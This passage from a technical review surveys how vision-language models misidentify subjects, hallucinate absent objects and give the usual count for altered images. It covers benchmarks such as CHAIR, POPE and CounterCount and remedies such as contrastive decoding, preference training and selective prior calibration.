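Venhoff and colleagues discarded every question whose subject the model had misidentified. Later studies kept such cases and compared failures to recognise the subject with failures to recall the fact. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, tested four VLMs on questions about famous subjects and about plant and animal species. Depending on the model and dataset, the model recognised the subject but could give the fact only after the question named the subject in 13% to 21% of questions. In another 37% to 64%, it recognised the subject but got the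 fact wrong even with the name.

Gemma-3-12B was one of the four models, so a model with no overall gap in the earlier test can still fail on particular facts. Vo and colleagues counted the questions where naming the subject changed a wrong answer to a right one, but not those where it did the reverse, so some of the 13% to 21% may be random variation between attempts.

In models that reason at length before answering, recognition seems to be the larger problem. Min, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, tested four such models with 9 to 30 billion parameters, including Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3.8-27B. On average, 76.3% of the models' errors came from mistaking the subject for something else. When the researchers replaced the picture with the subject's name, the models answered 84.9% of those questions correctly. These results may differ from those of Vo and colleagues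 partly because the two studies defined recognition differently. Vo and colleagues tested only whether a model could accept the right name and reject three wrong ones, which is easier than coming up with the name.

Such errors can be convincing because the stated fact may be true of the subject the model mistakenly identified. In one of Min and colleagues' examples, a model described a painting of Saints Peter and Paul as two scholars in discussion and identified it as *The Two Doctors*. It had overlooked the keys, the traditional emblem of Saint Peter. Inserting a distinguishing detail like this into a model's reasoning, just before its first wrong guess, raised the rate of correct identification by 13.3 points, compared with 2.1 points for inserting a further general description of the picture. Training two smaller models to look for such details improved their recognition by about two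 points, to 34.5% and 37.7%.

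## Naming objects that are not in the picture

Mistaking Saint Peter for a doctor is an error about something that is in the picture. Models also describe things that are not there at all, which researchers call object hallucination. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced a measure of it that is still in wide use, called CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). It has two versions:

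CHAIRi = false objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = captions with at least one false object / all captions

In one of their examples, a model captioned a photograph "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", but there was no bench. One of the three objects named in the caption is false, so its CHAIRi is one third, and it counts as one faulty caption in CHAIRs. The caption scored 0.87 on CIDEr, a standard measure of similarity to human captions. Another model's caption, which was correct and didn't mention a bench, scored only 0.54.

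CHAIR covers 80 kinds of everyday object that human annotators marked in COCO, a large collection of photographs. An object counts as present if an annotator outlined it or if a person mentioned it in a caption. CHAIR doesn't count false objects outside the 80 kinds or objects the model leaves out, so a model can improve its score by mentioning fewer objects.

The captioning models of 2018 named an object that was not in the picture in 7.4% to 17.7% of their captions. The models that did so more often tended to make errors that a language model would predict from the preceding words alone, such as "fork" after "a plate of food with broccoli and a". Training a model to maximise its CIDEr score often increased the share of faulty captions, in one case from 8.4% to 13.6%. These small networks predate large language models, but they already had a strong language prior and a training target that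 rewarded plausible guesses.

Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, applied CHAIR to early VLMs. When asked for a short caption, LLaVA named a false object 32.7% of the time, compared with 13.0% for OSCAR, an older and smaller model. InstructBLIP, which like LLaVA includes a large language model, did so only 3.7% of the time, so including one did not always make things worse. Li and colleagues suggest that training data explains the difference. A text-only language model wrote LLaVA's training examples and may have added objects that were not in the pictures, so LLaVA could have learned to do the same. InstructBLIP's examples were shorter and came from existing public datasets. But LLaVA's captions were also much longer, averaging 64.3 words to InstructBLIP's 8.5, which gave it far more chances to name a false object.

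The wording of the request also affects the rate. LLaVA's rose to 62.7% when the researchers asked for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption".

### Yes-or-no questions

To get a more stable measure, Li and colleagues built POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), a test made up of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" It uses 500 COCO photographs, with three questions for each about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. In the random version, the absent objects are chosen at random. In the popular version, they are the ones most common in the whole collection, and in the adversarial version, they are the ones that most often appear alongside the objects in the photograph. For a picture of a dining table, an adversarial question might be about a chair.

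The main score, F1, combines precision, which is the share of "yes" answers that are right, with recall, which is the share of present objects that the model affirms:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model can get an F1 of 0.67 without using the picture. If it always answers "yes", its precision is one half and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 1/1.5, or 0.67, and its accuracy is 50%. MultiModal-GPT answered "yes" to every popular and adversarial question. InstructBLIP did better, with an accuracy of 88.7% on random questions, 81.4% on popular ones and 74.4% on adversarial ones. A model that partly relies on its prior should do worst on the adversarial questions, because they ask about the objects its prior makes most likely.

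### What the scores no longer distinguish

By 2025, models' POPE scores were close together. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, tested 17 open models, whose average F1 scores ranged only from 85.7% to 90.1%. They also checked the labels and found that, among the questions whose official answer was "yes", 9.3% had the wrong answer and another 13.8% were ambiguous. For "no" questions, the figures were 1.7% and 4.3%. Annotators had, for example, labelled a scooter as a motorcycle and missed people behind glass.

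Correcting the labels and dropping the ambiguous questions changed the models' ranking. InternVL2.5-26B fell from first place to tenth, and Ovis2-4B rose from third to first. On random questions, most models' false positives almost doubled, because the old labels had marked some absent objects as present. *DASH* (2025) also describes the test as saturated, because current models say that few absent objects are present and many of the remaining apparent mistakes are labelling errors.

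POPE scores also depend on how researchers run the test. *Cognitive Pivot Points and Visual Anchoring* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy was between 81% and 83% on all three sets of questions when the model always chose the most probable word. In *When Prompts Override Vision*, Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) report 88.3% for the same model and 87.6% for the much older LLaVA-1.5-7B. These two scores are close, but when a question wrongly assumed that an object was present, Qwen2.5-VL corrected it 64% of the time and LLaVA only 6%.

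Research on remedies still relies heavily on old models. In November 2026, *When Instruction-Visual Binding Weakens* reported that its new method achieved F1 scores of 87.7% with LLaVA-1.5 and 85.6% with InstructBLIP. Khayatan and colleagues say they used LLaVA-1.5 to allow comparison with earlier work. This is reasonable, but as a result much of the evidence on causes and remedies comes from models far weaker than today's best.

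### Why models add objects

One cause is that models associate objects that often appear together. Li and colleagues found that about half of the false objects in VLM captions were among the ten most common kinds of object in COCO. In pictures with a dining table, 56% to 66% of the false objects were among the ten that most often appear with dining tables. Rohrbach and colleagues had earlier tested captioning models on object combinations missing from their training data. The share of faulty captions rose for almost all of the models, in one case from 8.4% to 11.3%.

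A tendency to answer "yes" also leads models to report absent objects, and its strength varies between models. On Neuhaus and Hein's adversarial questions with the original labels, InternVL2.5-26B-MPO affirmed 34% of the absent objects and missed 4% of the present ones. PaliGemma-3B affirmed only 5% of the absent objects but missed 23% of the present ones. Part of the difference in how often they report absent objects therefore comes from how readily they answer "yes" rather than how accurately they recognize objects.

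In longer answers, the text already written influences what comes next. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, had a model continue two versions of a description's opening, one of which had extra descriptive words but mentioned no extra objects. With continuations of the same length, the share containing a false object rose from 20.0% to 31.7% when the opening was more descriptive. The share of false objects among all those mentioned hardly changed, from 23.7% to 24.1%. The more descriptive opening may have led the model to name more objects, each about as likely to be false as before.

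The last suspected cause is loss of image information. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (2023) added visual noise to photographs and found that models then more often named absent objects that are common or that usually appear with the objects in the picture. This fits the banana calculation, in which a weaker signal gives the prior more influence. But ordinary photographs are not noisy, so the experiment does not show whether VLMs lose important information from a clear picture.

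### Where the information is lost

Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *NoLan*, asked whether the image encoder or the language model causes these errors. They took the random POPE questions that LLaVA-1.5 had answered wrongly and tested its image encoder, CLIP, alone. CLIP has a matching text encoder, so they could compare the image's vector with the vector for a phrase such as "A photo of a elephant" and count a high similarity as a "yes". CLIP was right in 83.0% of the cases. Ren and colleagues concluded that the encoder detects the objects and that the language model's prior causes most of the errors.

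The other reported figures weaken this conclusion. CLIP's precision of 83.7% and recall of 98.3% imply that the object was present in about 82% of these cases, so LLaVA usually erred by missing a real object rather than inventing one. Always answering "yes" would have scored about 82%, almost as well as CLIP. When the object was absent, CLIP was right only about 15% of the time. The experiment suggests that LLaVA misses objects that its encoder detects, but it provides almost no evidence that the encoder can detect when an object is absent.

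Ren and colleagues also compared LLaVA's predictions with those of its language model when it received only the text. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical:

D(p‖q) = Σ p × log(p/q)

Here p is the probability of each possible next word with the image, and q is its probability without the image. The average divergence was 1.20 when LLaVA answered correctly and 0.46 when it was wrong, so the wrong answers were closer to what the model would have predicted without the picture. This is consistent with the prior causing the errors, but uncertainty could produce the same result. Without the picture, the model was right 47.6% of the time, about as often as guessing. If a picture leaves the model uncertain, its predictions will resemble the guesses it makes without one, even if the encoder caused the error.

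*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that the information reaches the language model. The researchers trained probes on LLaVA-1.5-7B's internal vectors to predict whether the object in a question was present. The probes succeeded from about layer 8, while the model's wrong "yes" formed by about layer 12. At least some of the information needed to avoid the error was therefore inside the language model before the wrong answer formed. However, the probes learned from labelled examples, and the model may be unable to use the same pattern.

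### Questions that assume an object

People often ask about an object as if it were there. Khayatan and colleagues built a test called HalluScope to measure how much this matters. For a photograph of a baseball game, it asks whether the picture contains a bat, which is present, a statue, which is absent and unrelated, and a baseball cap, which is absent but plausible. It then asks what logo appears on the batter's cap. The right response to this last question is to point out that there is no cap. The results, in per cent correct, were:

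| Model | Present object | Unrelated absent object | Plausible absent object | Plausible absent object, assumed present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.9 | 89.2 | 58.5 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 93.3 | 96.6 | 85.3 | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.1 | 95.2 | 80.7 | 64.4 |

The last two columns concern the same absent objects, so the drop between them must come from the change in question. LLaVA often said an object was absent when asked directly, but described it when another question assumed it was there. Better vision alone would not prevent this confabulation, because the model can already give the right answer. The format may exaggerate the effect, since "no" is a natural answer to a direct question but not to a question about a logo. The comparison between models is also imperfect, because the researchers used Qwen2-VL to help settle uncertain labels when they built the test, which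 may have raised its scores.

### Support from the image and support from the text

*VisER* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's internal vectors to detect false objects in its descriptions. A false object can seem well supported inside the model, either because it fits words already written or because something else in the picture suggests it. VisER therefore gives each object two scores.

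The first, Visual Evidence, depends on whether the image patches point to that particular object. The researchers convert each patch's vector into probabilities for words, as if the model were about to write one, and add up the probability of the object's name. They use this total to scale a measure of how well the object fits the context. The other score, Visual Reliance, compares the two sources of support:

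Visual Reliance = image support / (image support + text support)

Image support is the similarity between the object's vector and the image patches that point to it. Text support is the similarity between the object's name and the most closely related words already in the description. The final score is a weighted average of Visual Evidence and Visual Reliance.

Two examples show why both scores are necessary. A model describing a bathroom mentioned toothbrushes that were not there. They fitted the scene, but a low Visual Reliance score indicated that the image was not the main source of support. In another picture, a model named a ski because it had detected poles and a person in motion. Visual Reliance was high because the support came from the image, but Visual Evidence was low because no patch clearly showed a ski.

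Across four VLMs on COCO pictures, VisER gave an object that was in the picture a higher score than one that was not 84.9% of the time on average, where chance is 50%. The best earlier method averaged 81.3%. Scoring objects only by the probability the model gave to their names averaged 63.0%, so a model can be nearly as confident when it names an object that is not in the picture as when it names one that is.

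### How contrastive decoding works

If the language prior causes false objects, subtracting it should help. Contrastive decoding tries to do this without any further training. A language model gives every possible next word a score, and the word's probability is proportional to e raised to that score. Scores therefore behave like logarithms of probabilities, and the multiplication in Bayes' rule becomes addition:

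score with image = score without image + fit between image and word

This leaves out a constant that is the same for every word and so does not affect the choice. The difference between the two scores measures how much the image favours the word. Contrastive decoding adds this difference again, multiplied by a strength a:

new score = score with image + a × (score with image − score without image)

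= (1 + a) × score with image − a × score without image

Suppose a model is describing a beach photograph that shows an umbrella but no surfboard. In this invented example, "surfboard" scores 2.0 with the image and 2.5 without it, while "umbrella" scores 1.8 with it and 0.5 without. Ordinarily the model would choose "surfboard", because 2.0 is higher than 1.8. With a = 1, "surfboard" gets 2 × 2.0 − 2.5 = 1.5 and "umbrella" gets 2 × 1.8 − 0.5 = 3.1, so the model chooses "umbrella" instead. The image lowers the score of "surfboard" and raises that of "umbrella", and the method exaggerates both changes.

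In terms of Bayes' rule, the method leaves the prior unchanged but counts the image evidence 1 + a times. With a = 1, the 10-to-1 evidence for a green banana would count as 100 to 1, enough to overcome the prior for "yellow". An ideal reasoner would count the evidence only once, so the method helps only if the model otherwise gives the image too little weight.

The method can also make the error more likely when the image suggests the false object, as the poles suggested a ski. Suppose "surfboard" scores 2.0 with the image but only 0.2 without it, because the sea is visible in the image and nothing in the text suggests a beach. The new score is then 2 × 2.0 − 0.2 = 3.8, and "surfboard" beats "umbrella" by more than before. As Chen and colleagues point out, the method helps only when the image raises the score of the real object by more than that of the false one. This condition may not hold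 for many associated objects, because the picture of the table is what raises the score of "chair".

The subtraction can also promote absurd words. With a = 1, the new probability is proportional to the square of the probability with the image divided by the probability without it. A word with a probability of 0.001 with the image and 0.000001 without it would rank above a word with a probability of 0.5 in both cases. Huang notes that such methods therefore need a plausibility limit, which removes words to which the model gives a low probability when it has the full input.

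The methods differ in how they obtain the score "without" the image. NoLan removes the image, while the 2023 method, visual contrastive decoding (VCD), adds noise to it. Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) keeps the image but adds a misleading instruction, and self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only the least informative image patches.

### Measured gains and costs

Ren and colleagues reported that LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on adversarial COCO questions rose from 79.0% to 80.9% with VCD and to 83.2% with the simple version of NoLan, in which a = 1. On random questions, the simple version raised precision from 92.1% to 96.7% and recall from 72.8% to 75.6%, so the model invented fewer objects and missed fewer.

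But the ordinary model in this comparison chose its words by sampling, drawing them at random according to their probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable word, so it avoids some errors caused by drawing a less probable one. The plausibility limit makes sampling behave more like greedy decoding. Bendre and colleagues found that greedy decoding accounted for most of the improvement that VCD, SID and ICD brought to captions. When they replaced the contrast with random noise of similar size, the scores stayed the same or improved. They did not test NoLan, but doubling the scores also concentrates probability on the most probable words, so some of NoLan's gain may have the same cause.

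Another objection is that some methods only make the model say "yes" more often. In *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025), the model with greedy decoding answered "yes" to 39.2% of random COCO questions, when the correct share was half. VCD raised this to 46.4%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On adversarial questions about GQA images, the model already said "yes" 54.0% of the time. VCD raised this to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

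Chen and colleagues separated the two kinds of "yes" (all figures in per cent):

| Method | "Yes" when the object is present | "Yes" when it is absent | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast | 74.4 | 8.1 | 83.1 |
| VCD | 76.6 | 10.4 | 83.1 |
| SID | 78.3 | 8.9 | 84.7 |
| ICD | 72.9 | 7.0 | 82.9 |
| AvisC | 76.0 | 7.0 | 84.5 |

VCD and SID made the model affirm more real objects and more false ones. SID had the highest accuracy, even though it increased the error it was meant to reduce. ICD made the model answer "no" more often. Only AvisC, which alters the image information the model receives for the comparison, led it to affirm more real objects and fewer false ones, so the objection does not apply to every contrastive method.

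Bendre and colleagues tested whether the correction targets false answers. They took questions to which the model had answered "yes" and checked whether VCD pushed the wrong answers towards "no" more than the right ones. In random pairs of one wrong and one right answer, it did so 52.3% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The figure was 63.9% for ICD and 69.1% for SID, but on average SID pushed both wrong and right answers further towards "yes", and the right ones more strongly.

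In Khayatan and colleagues' tests, VCD left the share of captions that named an absent object at 53.0% for LLaVA and raised it from 37.8% to 49.0% for Qwen2-VL. *ClearSight* (2025) notes that processing a second, distorted image makes answering much slower, and that subtracting the language prior can make the text less coherent.

### Training on preferences

The alternative is to change the model. Khayatan and colleagues trained VLMs on about 20,000 examples, each consisting of a picture, a request, a well-grounded response and a false one. Their method is a version of direct preference optimisation, which makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one. For each pair, training minimises

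loss = −w × log σ(β × (r_good − r_bad))

where r is the logarithm of how many times more probable a response has become since training began, σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the difference counts. The weight w is 1 for pairs that are nearly the same and 3 for pairs with a clear contrast, such as one response that denies an absent object and another that describes it.

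These are the results before and after training, in per cent:

| Measure | LLaVA-1.5 before | LLaVA-1.5 after | Qwen2-VL before | Qwen2-VL after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions with a false object | 53.0 | 14.8 | 37.8 | 19.4 |
| Corrects a false assumption | 5.9 | 84.7 | 58.0 | 82.8 |
| Rejects a plausible absent object | 58.5 | 81.3 | 85.3 | 84.8 |
| Recognises a present object | 94.9 | 84.3 | 93.3 | 92.0 |
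| Accepts a true assumption | 100 | 72.4 | 88.0 | 69.6 |

Training reduced mentions of true objects as well as false ones. The share of present objects that LLaVA recognised fell by 10.6 points. Both models also became more likely to reject a question about something that was in the picture. LLaVA's accuracy on POPE fell from 87.6% to 85.7%.

The improvement is still more than a shift towards answering "no". On CP-Bench, the separate test reported in the last row of the table, the original LLaVA accepted every true assumption and corrected only 0.5% of the false ones. After training, it accepted 72.4% of the true ones and corrected 73.5% of the false ones. A model that had just become more sceptical would have lost about as much on the true assumptions as it gained on the false ones.

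Khayatan and colleagues consider the tradeoff worthwhile where safety matters, because they regard a false object as more harmful than a missed one. Which error is more harmful depends on the task, though. A system that looks for obstacles on a road may do more harm by missing a real one than by reporting a false one.

The trade-off was milder in a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL. Its share of captions with a false object fell only from 28.6% to 24.9%, but its recognition of objects that were present hardly changed, from 94.1% to 93.9%. Qwen3-VL, which is newer still, corrected 81.6% of false assumptions without this training, close to what Qwen2-VL achieved with it. Its developers had trained it much more heavily after the initial stage, so ordinary progress in training may also be reducing this error.

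However, a model that names fewer absent objects in its captions does not necessarily answer questions more accurately. SENTINEL, another preference-based method, cut the share of LLaVA's captions that named an absent object to 9.0%, lower than Khayatan and colleagues' method did. But the model then corrected only 4.8% of false assumptions, slightly fewer than before.

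## Counting parts of familiar things that have been altered

Tests for invented objects mostly use ordinary photographs, in which counting a dog's legs and recalling how many legs dogs have both give four. In a counterfactual image, edited to contradict common knowledge, the two methods give different answers, as they did with the green banana. If the dog has been given a fifth leg, counting gives five and recall gives four.

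The bias rate is the share of answers about an altered picture that give the usual number of parts instead of the number shown. A model that counts badly should give a variety of wrong numbers, so a high bias rate suggests that the model is answering from prior knowledge.

HallusionBench, VLind-Bench and ViLP had already tested models on pictures that contradict common knowledge. But Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, point out that many of the questions in these tests name the object or contain a leading statement, as in "Does the car have square wheels?" This wording may cause the error, as it did when a question about the logo on a cap led models to describe a cap that was not there. Their test, VLMBias, uses neutral questions, such as how many legs "this animal" has.

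### Familiar subjects with one detail changed

Vo and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. On unaltered pictures of familiar subjects, all five scored 100%. On the altered set, their average accuracy was 17.05% and their bias rate was 75.7%. These are the averages by subject, in per cent:

| Subject | Alteration | Correct | Usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
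| Animals | One extra leg | 2.1 | 94.1 |
| Car and shoe logos | Changed number of stripes, circles or similar features | 6.1 | 93.0 |
| Flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 9.3 | 88.9 |
| Chess pieces | One piece removed or replaced | 26.3 | 67.9 |
| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | 2.3 | 93.5 |
| Optical illusions | Half of the drawings changed so that the right answer reverses | 50.9 | 49.1 |
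| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22.4 | 43.5 |

The overall average can mislead because it includes the illusion questions, which are yes/no. Half of the illusion drawings are unaltered originals, so guessing would score about 50%. On the altered illusion drawings alone, accuracy was 23.7%. The average for the other six subjects is 11.4%. The grids also differ from the other subjects because the researchers invented the patterns, so the "usual" answer is the one that the surrounding cells suggest, not a fact the models had memorised.

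The perfect scores on unaltered pictures show that the models knew the usual numbers, but not that they could count, since recall alone would have given the same answers. Some of the tasks are hard counting problems. For example, a Go board has 19 lines in each direction, and no model answered correctly when the board was altered.

The errors persisted when questions were repeated and when the task was changed. o4-mini and Sonnet 3.7 answered each question five times and gave their most frequent answer 93% of the time. The models were right 25.1% of the time when asked questions such as whether a five-legged puma was "an animal with 4 legs". They noticed the difference in only 11.8% of cases when shown the original and altered animals side by side and asked whether the two had the same number of legs.

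*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports similar results from a separate test. Accuracy on its counting questions was 83.1% with original images and 17.0% with altered ones, and 77.9% of the answers about altered images followed the prior. In that test, however, showing both versions together often improved accuracy, so the failure to compare pictures may be specific to certain models or images.

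Vo and colleagues suspected that the rest of the picture was prompting the usual answer, so they cut the relevant object out of its surroundings. The bias rate fell from 75.7% to 35.1%, but accuracy rose only about half as much, by 21.09 points to 38.1%, because other wrong answers increased from about 7% of the total to 27%. The surroundings had prompted many of the errors, but the models also had trouble counting, which the bias had masked.

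Newer models do better, though unevenly. GPT-5 scored 30.7% on VLMBias, with 84.7% on chess pieces and 4.8% on animals. ByteDance Seed's *Seed 2.0 Official Launch* reports industry-leading results on the test for the company's own models, in a comparison with other models where scores range from 21.4 to 77.4.

### A larger test with smaller numbers

VLMBias includes large counts, so models' errors on it can come from difficulty in counting rather than bias. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by keeping most of the numbers small. Its test has 554 pairs of images, each with an ordinary picture and a copy in which one feature appears an unusual number of times, such as a parrot with four legs or a car with six wheels. An image generator made the pictures, and people checked every pair. The models choose from four numbers, including the number shown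 and the usual number.

The researchers tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, with reasoning turned off. The models' mean accuracy fell from 91.6% on ordinary pictures to 49.5% on altered ones, while human accuracy fell from 98.9% to 97.5%. The human scores are majority votes among 25 people who had passed a screening test, so a typical individual would probably do a little worse. In Vo and colleagues' own human study, people who saw an altered animal for two seconds gave the right number 93.8% of the time. When they saw it for a fifth of a second, they were right half the time and gave the animal's usual number in 34% of cases. This suggests that people also rely on expectation when they barely glimpse a picture, but two seconds is usually enough for them to count correctly.

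The models gave the usual number for 39.1% of the altered pictures and another wrong number for 11.4%, so the usual number made up 77% of their errors. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong options, it would have made up 33%.

Ranking these models by their accuracy on ordinary pictures would be misleading. Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on those, at 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on the altered ones, where Gemma-4-31B, a much smaller open model, scored 64.6%. Within most model families, larger versions had lower bias rates. Vo and colleagues found the opposite in two older families, such as Qwen2.5-VL, where the bias rate was 52.6% for the 7-billion-parameter version and 67.9% for the 72-billion-parameter one. A larger model may have both better vision and a stronger prior, in which case the effect of size would depend on which improved more.

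Results also varied by subject, with models giving the usual number for 73% of altered insects and other crawling creatures but only 9% of altered houses. The banana calculation would predict this difference, because houses vary in how many chimneys they have while insects all have six legs. But insect legs are also harder to count because they are thin and numerous.

Models missed removed parts far more often than added ones, with a bias rate of 64% to 67% for removals and 22% to 36% for additions. Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that a missing part is easier to overlook. Another possible reason is that photographs often hide a leg, so a dog with three visible legs usually has four. A model could still count this way in this test, even though the edited areas were in full view. Reporting a fourth leg on a three-legged dog is much like naming an object that is not in the picture.

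### Words or recognition as the trigger

Vo and colleagues attribute these errors largely to knowledge learned from text, such as that chickens have two legs, overriding the picture. To test this, they wrote the subject's name, such as "Adidas", above each image. Average accuracy fell from 17.05% to 12.6%. When they instead put the name in the question, the average for two models fell from 18.4% to 13.7%.

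Alzahrani and colleagues did the reverse, replacing the name "this parrot" with "this animal". Accuracy and bias hardly changed across the 16 models. They conclude that the bias starts with vision, and that recognising a parrot is enough to make the model recall the usual number.

These results conflict less than they seem to. In Vo and colleagues' experiment, naming the subject in the question had its largest effect on chess pieces, where accuracy fell by 17.5 points and the bias rate rose from 69% to 91%. It had no effect on animals, for which the bias rate was already 99%. A photograph of an animal may prompt the usual number so strongly that adding the name makes no difference, while a diagram of a chessboard may prompt it less strongly, so that the name has more effect.

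Neither experiment shows where the model learned the usual number. Recognising a parrot could bring up a fact that the backbone learned from text before it received any images. Researchers would have to compare models trained on different text or different pictures to find out. Memorised facts also don't explain all the errors, since 56% of the wrong answers on the patterned grids followed the surrounding cells.

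Models often fail to recall facts about a landmark they recognise in a photograph. But they may recall the number of legs on a dog more easily because that fact is far more common and because a dog is easier to recognise than a particular glacier.

A more direct way to measure the prior is to ask the same question without the picture. *When Model Priors Conflict with Visual Evidence* (Chen, Hu and Luo, 2026) did this for pairs of ordinary and altered images that involve colours, materials and relations between things as well as counting. Qwen3-VL-32B answered 96.5% of multiple-choice questions correctly on the ordinary images and 66.5% on the altered ones. In most categories, the wrong answers tended to match the option the model preferred without an image. This is good evidence that the prior influences the errors, whether the model learned it from text or from pictures.

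The wording of a question can also determine whether a model answers from the picture or from prior knowledge. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry. It analyses cases in which a model, given the same picture, names the colour shown when asked about the strawberry "here" and the normal colour when asked what colour strawberries usually are.

### Information that does not reach the answer

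Vo and colleagues trained probes to distinguish four-legged from five-legged mammals using the internal vectors of a small VLM, LLaVA-OneVision. The probes were 95.3% accurate on the encoder's output, 91.2% after the connector and 89.1% at the backbone's last layer. The model's own answers were right 49.7% of the time, no better than guessing, and it answered "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals. Most of the information was apparently still present at the end of the backbone but had almost no effect on the answer.

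This experiment has two weaknesses. The fifth leg came from an image editor, so the probes may have learned to detect traces of editing instead of legs. The model's backbone is also very small, at half a billion parameters, and it counts poorly even without a misleading prior. It could tell four plain rectangles from five only 65.5% of the time, although probes trained on its vectors were over 98% accurate. The model's failure to use visual information is therefore partly a general problem.

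Alzahrani and colleagues looked at attention. When Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly about an altered picture, the position that produces the answer gave 35% more attention to the counted parts than when it answered wrongly. For Gemma-3-4B, the difference was 20%. Since this is only a correlation, the researchers also increased the attention directly. The attention that one position gives to another is

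attention to position j = exp(z_j) / Σ exp(z_k)

where z_j is a score that the model computes and the sum covers all positions. Adding log α to the scores of the counted parts multiplies their weight by α before the division. If those parts receive 10% of the attention and α is 3, their share rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9), or 25%.

In 14 open models, this change raised accuracy on altered pictures by 3.3 points on average. It relied on people drawing boxes around the relevant parts, and the researchers chose the best of 12 settings for each model, which favours the method. They note that a wider search might find stronger settings, but on the results so far, a lack of attention explains only a small part of a gap of about 42 points. Vo and colleagues also found cases where attention was not the problem, such as Qwen2.5-VL-7B answering "four" even though it attended strongly to all five circles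 in an altered Audi logo.

### Difficult counting, artificial pictures and useful priors

VLMs count badly in general, but this alone does not explain their errors on altered pictures. In CounterCount, accuracy on these pictures falls from 69% when the right number is two to 20% when it is seven or more. Difficulty alone would not make 77% of the errors give the usual number, but it can make the bias worse by weakening the visual signal. Chen and colleagues' results show that the problem also affects colours, materials and relations.

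The pictures are also artificial, and generated images might confuse models in ways that people do not notice. This cannot be the main cause of the errors in VLMBias, because models also failed on flags and game boards drawn with ordinary code. A stronger objection is that five-legged dogs are rare, so a 50% error rate on them is weak evidence of how often models are wrong in everyday use. That is true, but the unusual detail may be what someone needs to know, as with the rare anatomical variations that Chen and colleagues mention, such as a hand with six fingers.

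The most important objection to weakening the prior is that it is usually right. It helps a model read a blurred or partly hidden picture, so weakening it everywhere could cause more errors than it corrects.

### Warnings, blurring and calibration

The simplest remedy is to warn the models. When Alzahrani and colleagues told them that some images had been altered and that they should count only what they saw, accuracy on altered images rose by 4.3 points to 53.8%, with little effect on ordinary ones. Human accuracy barely changed, from 97.5% to 97.8%. In VLMBias, telling models to rely only on the image raised accuracy by 1.9 points, and asking them to check their answers raised it by 2.7.

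Vo and colleagues got a larger gain from a much stronger hint. They gave GPT-4.1 labelled examples of a four-legged and a five-legged animal, then told it that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. Its accuracy on animals rose from 9.5% to 60.8%, but this gain is hard to interpret because a model with that information could guess "five" for a dog without counting. The same hint raised o4-mini's accuracy only to 8.3%, and some of its answers contradicted the labels on the examples.

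Alzahrani and colleagues made the subject harder to recognise by blurring everything except the counted parts, which raised accuracy by 4.3 points. This is far less than the gain from removing the background in VLMBias, perhaps because a sharp leg or feather still identifies a bird. Letting four of the models reason before answering raised accuracy by a similarly small 3.8 points.

Chen and colleagues tried to correct the prior only where it does harm. Their correction is a rescaled form of contrastive decoding:

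corrected score = score with image − λ × score without image

In terms of the earlier strength a, λ = a/(1 + a), so a = 1 corresponds to λ = 0.5.

An invented example shows why using one fixed λ can produce wrong answers. Suppose we ask a model how many heads a dog has and, without a picture, "one" leads "two" by 3 points. With a picture of a two-headed dog, "one" still leads by 1 point. Setting λ = 0.5 changes the lead to 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5, so the model correctly switches to "two". With a clear picture of an ordinary dog, "one" might lead by 4 points and stay ahead after the correction. But with a poor picture of an ordinary dog, "one" might lead by only 1 point, and the correction would wrongly switch the answer to "two".

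The researchers' method, Selective Prior Calibration, therefore predicts a separate λ for each question from 13 features of the scores. It changes the original answer only if the new one leads by a wide enough margin and the scores meet certain other conditions. They fitted it on 70 pairs of images and tested it on another 230. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, first for altered and then for ordinary pictures. It includes two methods from the research on invented objects, VCD and NoLan:

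| Method | Qwen3-VL-32B, multiple choice | LLaVA-1.6-34B, multiple choice | Qwen3-VL-32B, yes/no | LLaVA-1.6-34B, yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | −0.9 / 0.0 | +2.6 / −1.7 | +1.3 / 0.0 | −0.4 / 0.0 |
| NoLan | +4.8 / −1.7 | +11.7 / −3.5 | +15.2 / −0.9 | +24.8 / −8.7 |
| Fixed λ of 0.8 | +10.4 / −2.2 | +11.3 / −0.9 | +17.4 / −0.9 | +33.0 / −13.9 |
| Selective calibration | +7.8 / +0.4 | +7.0 / −0.4 | +22.2 / −1.7 | +23.9 / −4.8 |

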